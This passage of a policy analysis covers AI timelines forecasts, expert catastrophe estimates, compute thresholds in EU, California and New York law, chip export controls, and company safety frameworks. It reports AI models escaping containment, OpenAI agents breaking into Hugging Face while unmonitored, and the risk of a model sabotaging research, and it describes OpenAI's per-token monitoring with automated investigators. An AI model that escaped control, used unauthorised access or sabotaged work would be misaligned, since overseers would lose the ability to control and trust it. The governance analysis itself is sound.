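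All six authors now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had previously given only even odds of one arriving before 2029. The authors also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

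Part of the new forecast came from running the old model many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those runs was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. I would trust the simpler extrapolations more, because the forecasters had considered the matching runs very unlikely three months earlier and could not establish why the model had been wrong. The matching runs also depend on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI accounts for half of it, the factor is 1.4.

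The forecasting group Sentinel has also brought forward its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported on 19 November in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. If Sentinel also relied on the METR report, the two revisions together provide little more evidence than one would.

### Disagreement about risk

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the experts' median estimates depended on how fast AI advances.

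| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures make it possible to test whether people disagree about risk because they expect different capabilities. Suppose two people accept the medians for 2100 and ignore the possibilities between slow and rapid progress. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 90%. Their estimates of catastrophe are then

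0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

So a very large disagreement about capability makes the second estimate about three times the first, and it can't produce an estimate above 10%. Yet three quarters of Epoch AI's 421 forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median for outcomes that bad in Grace and colleagues' survey was about 5%. The questions differ, but much of the disagreement must be about what highly capable AI would lead to.

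In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity, a question that better capability tests can't settle.

People also draw different conclusions from the same test scores. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagree more about how much the scores mean than about how quickly they will rise. Erdil has argued that AI able to replace human workers is decades away. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform most professionals at affordable cost would exist before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did.

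The most important forecasts about AI risk are also the hardest to check. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters who did well on AI capabilities have a much worse record on politics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI turns out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of about a million settled questions, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

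### Who answers, and what they are asked

One objection to these forecasts is that worried people volunteer for them. Epoch AI recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of them expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Yet they predicted FrontierMath results almost exactly, while LEAP's more carefully chosen members made forecasts half a year later that were far too low. Among Epoch AI's forecasters, those who expected human-level AI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late. These results are a reasonable defence of the group's benchmark forecasts, but not of its estimates of catastrophe.

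Herding is harder to dismiss. Lifland attributes one move to an earlier date partly to spending time around people who expected AI sooner. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that AI's benefit to programmers was doubling about every three and a half months. In August, Kokotajlo assumed five months instead, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, and this kept his forecast later than his own reading of the data implied. Deferring to good forecasters often improves accuracy, but it makes a group's agreement weaker evidence that the forecast is right. The forecasters' agreement in November is particularly weak evidence because they all used the same heavily redacted report. A panel can limit herding by collecting private answers before its members talk.

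Wording caused a serious error in LEAP's first report. The organisers asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

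Even a clear forecasting question can exclude an important event. LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count under the question because Anthropic had already released the models.

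Some forecasts can't be scored because they don't come with a clear probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that it is unclear how likely Anthropic thinks its prediction is. If the prediction fails, a 60% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.36 and a 20% forecast would get 0.04, where lower is better.

The shortage of settled questions will ease with time, since LEAP adds questions every month and many are due to be settled within a year or two. But a hundred settled questions about AI provide less evidence of forecasters' accuracy than a hundred questions on unrelated topics, because one unexpected acceleration in AI progress can determine the answers to most of the AI questions.

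### How far new evidence should move a forecast

An observation should move a forecast if it is much more likely under one view of the future than under another. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the view is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027. The assessor thinks the chance that AI would already be speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 was 50% if that forecast is right and 4% if it is wrong, the latter as in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. Seeing that speed-up raises the odds 12.5-fold, to about 3 to 1, or 76%. But METR might have overestimated the speed-up, so the assessor should also allow for a mistaken report. The table compares this observation with others. All the probabilities are illustrative.

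| Observation | Chance if research is automated by end of 2027 | Chance if not | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI certainly speeds up progress 1.7-fold | 50% | 4% | 76% |
| METR reports this, but may be wrong | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| A new model sets another benchmark record | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| By mid-2027, AI's contribution has stopped growing | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The second row is the best guide to METR's report. The report justifies more than doubling the forecast, but an assessor who ignored the chance of error would have raised it much too far. A benchmark record barely changes the forecast because almost everyone expects one.

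It helps to write down expectations beforehand. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an earlier expectation that AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks would be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks. The ratio turned out to be about 20. The article calls this a clear error and shifts towards expecting faster progress that year.

A forecast should also change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2027, including 25% for the first half of that year. If it has not happened by July, the chance for the rest of the year is 35 ÷ 75, or 47%. A forecaster who still says 60% in July should be able to name the new evidence that raised the estimate.

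## Legal thresholds and how they are amended

A number written into law, unlike a forecast, can be changed only by someone with the authority to amend it. The best-known numbers in AI law are compute thresholds, which are set at 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's and New York's laws.

### Why legislators count training compute

Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct than regulating training compute, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then somebody may have misused or stolen it. Developers have to plan training compute in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that a developer commits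 its chips between a few days and two weeks before training starts, and that training then takes two to six months. A regulator who hears about the run when the chips are committed therefore has months to prepare.

A compute threshold is also attractive because it spares small developers. At the chip prices and utilisation assumed in earlier sections, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model, and Belfield expects compliance to be a small fraction of the total cost for a company that does. He also says governments intended the 10^26 figure to rise over time, so that it would only ever cover a few frontier systems.

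CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticizes the AI Act's reliance on a single compute number as a significant departure from technological neutrality. It notes that the Act originally regulated AI systems according to how people use them, whatever the technology. Lawmakers added the compute rule after ChatGPT came out during their negotiations.

### How the EU's threshold works

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

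The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that this duty already applies at the planning stage. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and other evidence of its capabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that if the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions.

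The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. This is the obvious way to deal with an unusually efficient model, although the Act sets no deadline for starting or finishing the designation process.

A scientific panel can prompt the European Commission to act by sending a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel has 60 experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*), and an alert needs a simple majority of them, or 31 votes (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

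According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel was not appointed until June 2026, ten months after the duties on providers began. By late November it had helped write the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment. There is no public sign that by then the panel had issued an alert or that the Commission had designated a model below the threshold.

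The Commission can change the figure itself by adopting a *delegated act*, which amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the text and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. They can block the act but can't rewrite it. They have three months to object, and RGPD's *Article 97* shows that either can extend this by another three. A new threshold could therefore apply three to six months after adoption.

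The Commission has never used this power to change the threshold, although member states and experts have called for a revision. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended setting the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The Commission still had not committed to a change by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

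The EU amended the AI Act in less than eight months and kept the 10^25 threshold, so slow procedure does not explain why the threshold hasn't changed. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). Parliament and the Council negotiated them through the ordinary legislative procedure, which is supposed to be slow, and the resulting law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. The Commission also faces no deadline for amending the threshold. Its power to do so runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*.

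Enforcement also lags behind the rule. According to EUbusiness, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, who depend heavily on what companies tell them. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute.

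### California, New York and the withdrawn federal rule

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

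The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell before training that a new definition would cover them, and whether outsiders could check this. It can only advise, and a bill passed in 2027 through the normal procedure would take effect in January 2028, a year after the advice. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the threshold by regulation from 2027.

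Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, three months after California's SB 53. She and legislators had agreed on amendments that brought it close to the California law, including the same compute and revenue thresholds. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will report annually.

The federal government had used the same figure earlier, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The order also covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast enough networking, as Ansari describes. It let the Secretary of Commerce update these figures regularly, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

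| Procedure | Who decides | Time needed | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | Applies automatically; provider notifies | Two weeks | In operation since August 2025 |
| EU designation | Commission | No fixed period | None known |
| EU panel alert | 31 of 60 experts, then the Commission | No fixed period | None known |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after adoption | Not used on the threshold |
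| EU amending law | Parliament and Council | Under eight months for the 2026 law | Used, but the figure stayed the same |
| California's review | Department advises, legislature decides | About a year from advice to effect | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If California counts compute the same way, those models are not "frontier models" under its law. Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained even one model above that threshold, as outsiders think it has, but the duty to publish a report before release applies to each model separately. Nothing suggests that Anthropic stayed below 10^26 to avoid the law, and it has recommended a lower threshold.

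The EU's lower threshold does much better here, largely by accident. If the Commission had followed the advice to raise it to 10^26, the presumption would have missed the same models. Erben and colleagues did warn that they would probably have given different recommendations a year earlier, because the field was changing so fast.

### How many models exceed the threshold

The usual argument for raising the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is that it will soon cover too many models. Four known models had passed it by the end of 2023, and about 30 had by April 2025. That month, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would have passed it by the end of 2028.

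They first projected the total compute used for AI by averaging two estimates of its growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the first estimate three times the weight of the second, which comes to about 4.1-fold. Next they assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, about 90% had gone to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, about 9% to models between ten and a hundred times smaller than the largest, and the rest to even smaller models.

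The size of the largest model strongly affects the estimates in this method, since a few very large training runs can use up compute that would otherwise go to many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning varied the largest model's share of the year's training compute from 5% to 50% and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold, with the 90% interval.

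| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

When they applied the method to 2020–2023, all the actual counts fell within its intervals. This is weaker support than a test on later data would give, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

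The assumption about total compute has held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, well below the assumed 4.1-fold. However, the lower of the two growth estimates already allowed for the share of the world's chips used by AI developers to grow 1.5-fold a year. If it did, the computing power they used grew about 3.9-fold (2.6 × 1.5), close to the assumption. If their share stayed constant, the projection of total compute would be about four times too high after three years.

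The assumption about how developers divide their compute looks worse, because it comes from a period when each company's best model was usually also its largest. Kaplan's disclosure shows that this has changed. A company with 3 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute could train ten models on 3 × 10^26 each or sixty on 5 × 10^25 each. The second choice produces six times as many models above the EU's threshold and none above California's. The forecast for 10^26 may therefore be too high, and the one for 10^25 could be too low.

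These counts also differ from the number of models the EU must supervise. Some models are never sold in the EU, and image generators may not count as general-purpose, but companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. Other forecasts are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and across those dates their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007.

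Even 77 models would mean about two for each member of the Commission's evaluation unit, and 165 would mean between four and five. This workload is a good reason to hire more people or require less of old models, but a weaker reason to raise the threshold, because the models this would exclude are not necessarily the safe ones.

### Errors in both directions

A compute threshold has to rise over time if it is meant to follow the frontier, but fall if it is meant to cover a fixed level of danger. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations that follows them would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 in two years. One that covers a fixed capability would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period, even if training efficiency improved only threefold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 225.

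The AI Act defines high impact by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as those models improve. But the duties it imposes are about systemic risk, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after a better one appears. Erben and colleagues add that society may adapt to a capability, for example by using other AI models for defence, which would justify a higher threshold. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would use other rules for capabilities that spread to smaller ones.

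A fixed compute threshold can cover ordinary models while missing more capable ones. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was the most capable model when it came out in 2023. A model trained with the same amount of compute and 2023 methods would be ordinary today, but it would still be above the EU's threshold. An efficient developer can train a model far more capable than GPT-4 and stay under California's threshold. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 FLOP threshold.

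### Inference, distillation and fine-tuning

A developer can also improve a model in ways that add little or nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's Act, the withdrawn US order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them bases any duty on inference compute. In its illustrative example, a capability might take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. If those numbers were right for some dangerous ability, a model could have that ability with a tenth of the training compute needed to reach the EU's threshold and a hundredth of that needed to reach California's.

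Adding inference compute to the total would be a hard way to close this gap. A popular model's total would grow every day as people used it, so it would eventually pass any threshold without the model becoming more capable. A limit on compute per task would make more sense, but the user often chooses how much compute to use for a task, after the developer has released the model.

Distillation raises a different problem, because the smaller model benefits from compute that somebody else used to train the larger "teacher" model. A regulator could count the teacher's training compute as well, but then every small model that learned from a frontier model's answers would exceed the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model only if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour,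 that is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Fine-tuning usually costs even less. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs roughly $11 million. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards takes far less compute. The one-third rule sensibly protects small firms that adapt models for their customers, but it does not address this kind of misuse.

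The Commission can also change which models a threshold covers without changing the number, by updating its guidelines. These contain an annex on how to calculate training compute, and a separate section provides for their review and update (European Commission, 2025). If the Commission decided to count more of the compute used to generate training data, for example, some models would immediately move above 10^25. Updating the guidelines is quicker than adopting a delegated act, but Parliament and the Council cannot veto the change.

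According to Erben and colleagues, compute thresholds would become useless if companies kept reusing the same pretrained models and improving them with little additional compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. OpenAI's o3 is a possible counterexample, because it was far more capable than GPT-4o despite having almost the same pretraining loss. It is unclear whether that improvement took little compute, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used for o3's reinforcement learning.

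### Chips designed to fit under the limit

US export controls on AI chips have a longer record of revision. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, began to require a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China. The rule had two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One was 600 gigabytes per second for the links between chips. The other was 4,800 on a measure of processing performance:

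performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying that speed by the bit length gives 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

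The Bureau responded a year later, in October 2023, by dropping the limit on links and keeping the one on performance. It also added a limit on performance density, or performance divided by chip area, to stop customers from buying a larger number of small, efficient chips instead. A second tier of restrictions began at a performance of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 296 × 8 = 2,368.

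The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the original H100's, at 4 terabytes per second instead of 3.35, so it is much better suited to inference. The revised rule therefore had the same weakness as the compute thresholds. It restricted training much more than inference, just as inference was becoming more important.

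In April 2025, 18 months after the revision, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 as well. It reversed this decision in July. In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a January 2026 rule made chips with a performance score below 21,000 eligible for case-by-case review. The H200 scores 15,832, more than three times the original limit.

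This record shows that an agency can act quickly when it doesn't need a legislature. The same freedom made the rule unstable, because its largest change came from a decision about trade and diplomacy rather than new evidence about what the chips could do. The record also shows that companies can design around an exact published limit. Nvidia took about a month to offer a chip that met the first rule, and the government took nearly a year to change that rule. An AI developer could similarly plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under a limit of 10^26, and unlike Nvidia, it would also save money by doing so.

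Better thresholds would not have solved every problem with the controls. Ansari notes that the controls rely on officials to detect chips that are diverted through third countries, rented through the cloud or combined in large numbers, but give officials no way to do so.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

A *relative threshold* rises as the largest training run grows. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest model so far. Their median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for, although the intervals run from 6 to 35.

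The drawback is that one company's training run would determine which of its rivals the law covers. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is 7.3 × 10^25, which would put them above the threshold. If another company then trained a model on 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and a new model like Opus 4 would be exempt despite being just as dangerous. Erben and colleagues also worry that developers could not plan ahead, and that a leading company might disclose a large run to influence the threshold.

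Capability criteria avoid this because they concern the ability itself, but a regulator can't apply them until there is a model to test. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest keeping a compute threshold as the trigger, since no set of tests can cover every unknown danger, and using broad capability tests to adjust it. If a new model matches an older one's results with 30% of the compute, an expert panel could cut the threshold to 30% of its former value. They acknowledge that the details need more research. The panel would need accurate compute figures for both models, but outsiders' estimates have been wrong by a factor of four.

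A threshold based on a company's size or spending is much easier to check, because accountants already audit revenue. It could also cover all of a company's models, including the efficient ones. California's revenue test applies only to companies that have more than $500 million in revenue and have also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If either condition were enough, the law would cover Anthropic's smaller models, but also many large companies that train nothing dangerous, so it would also need a minimum level of spending on AI development. Any threshold based on size or spending would miss a small team that distils a dangerous model cheaply, and one based only on revenue would also miss a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet.

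Legislators could also add a tier instead of changing the existing threshold. ICFG, a European think tank, proposes a higher EU threshold for models that pose "severe" systemic risks, with stricter duties during training. The Commission could then keep the 10^25 threshold for notification and basic testing, which would address much of the complaint about burdens. But the new tier would miss efficient models for the same reason California's threshold does.

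Putting an expiry date on a compute threshold forces a decision about whether to renew or change it. One year would be a reasonable term and five years would be too long, because the compute needed for a given capability falls so quickly. However, a divided legislature might let the rule lapse without replacing it. It would be safer for the threshold to fall automatically, perhaps by a factor of three each year, unless the regulator published reasons for another figure. Companies would then know the default threshold years in advance.

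### Speed, certainty and accountability

Developers can reasonably expect to know which rules will apply before they spend $100 million on a training run. They plan the infrastructure three to twelve months ahead, so a threshold that changed within three months could affect a run already under way. The Commission could avoid this by applying each new threshold only to runs that start after it takes effect. A delegated act takes three to six months and training takes two to six, so the first model under the new threshold would be ready five to twelve months after the Commission's decision. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall and have an emergency procedure for developments they did not expect.

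Delegation also takes a politically important choice away from elected legislators. Moving the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would free dozens of models from safety duties. Parliament and the Council can veto such a change, which provides some accountability. The Commission is much less accountable for leaving the threshold alone, because it does not have to explain why an old number still reflects the state of the art.

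California must review its threshold by a set date each year, but it has no quick way to act on the result. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold within months, but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so. A regulator with both a yearly deadline and the power to act quickly would have to say publicly each year whether the threshold still made sense, and could change it before the next generation of models was finished.

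## Decisions taken between reviews: capability triggers, release limits and pauses

Even a regulator that reviews its thresholds every year will see several new frontier models released between reviews. In the meantime, somebody has to decide whether each model needs more protection or should stay unreleased. AI companies have written rules for these decisions into their safety frameworks, and in 2026 the US government also began to intervene in individual releases.

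### How an if-then commitment works

Under the usual design, a company promises to take a certain precaution if a model can do a certain thing. The design has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard agreed in advance and someone with the authority to decide. Anthropic (2026) explains that it chose this design in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs, to prepare for risks that did not exist yet.

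Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The agreed safeguards, known as ASL-3, include programs that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and may go ahead.

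The warning has to come before the model reaches the dangerous level, because companies test only at intervals and need time to prepare safeguards. If m is the number of months between tests, s the months needed for the safeguards and d the doubling time of the capability, then

warning level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((m + s) / d)

Suppose m and s are both three months. With a doubling time of seven months, the company should start preparing when a model reaches 55% of the dangerous level. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it should start at just under a third of that level. A warning level that was adequate in 2025 could therefore be far too high in 2026.

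Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may lower these thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy set a fixed margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company dropped this margin in October 2024 because nobody could confidently predict how large it needed to be.

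### What prompts a new assessment

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The information can be seven months old when the next report replaces it, and at METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow almost fourfold in seven months. To shorten this lag, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but that determination may come well after its staff start using the model.

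The 2024 version of the policy depended more on compute. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after pretraining. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it quadruples in about six months, so the two limits would roughly coincide.

Google DeepMind's main trigger is release, and it carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Lighter checks after training runs help it decide. If a model could help people misuse biology or break into computers, the company's framework requires safeguards on its use only for external release, but requires protection against theft earlier.

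OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind this process in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

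METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and how the company will update its policy. Nine cover how often the company will test its models, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### When a test is inconclusive

Anthropic expected its thresholds to produce clearer answers than they did. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

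Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This protected the public but left the question unsettled, and the uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to take the same precaution.

Anthropic handled automated research differently. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Instead of treating the threshold as crossed, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. This was a reasonable compromise, because crossing the threshold would mainly have required the company to make a case about that risk. Still, the same kind of doubt led Anthropic to take a precaution in the other area, while here it judged the model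 to be below the threshold.

At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment, possibly with outside experts. If the company then decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. This is sensible after a false alarm, but if it happened with several models in a row, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was calibrating the threshold better or gradually loosening the rule.

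OpenAI introduced a much more specific rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its monitoring had not covered the model responsible. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Even a good safeguard fails if it depends on an estimate of capability that is too low.

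OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which programs inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If the teams can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

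This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and it has a time limit. It would be hard to copy for a whole model, since nobody can settle a question about biological weapons in 30 minutes, but a company could set a limit of several weeks. The monitoring also takes a fair amount of compute, roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If OpenAI monitored inference that used 30% of its chips, the monitoring would take another 6% of the fleet, so Constantin overstates the amount by describing it as a fifth of the machine.

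### Companies that rewrite their own triggers

Company frameworks change much faster than laws. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. The EU's compute threshold has not changed since the AI Act took effect. The table lists some of Anthropic's changes and its reasons for them.

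| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently now prompts more tests instead of stricter safeguards | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify the safeguards |
| October 2024 | Six months allowed between full assessments instead of three | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main threats at this level did not depend on insiders stealing the model |
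| February 2026 | Company plans separated from recommendations for the whole industry | One company can't contain the risk alone |
| April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress" means progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | Steady progress does not cross the automated research threshold, even if it would be much slower without AI | Steady progress need not lead to acceleration |

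Critics can point to the timing of some of these changes. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The July change took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR believed had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research.

The July change also affects what Anthropic's threshold covers. If AI makes a company's progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but this only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasonably argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this example the opposing effects might keep cancelling out. But AI would be doing most of the research at such a company, and it could sabotage that research whether or not progress was speeding up. The separate threshold for misaligned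 AI in high-stakes settings would have to cover this danger.

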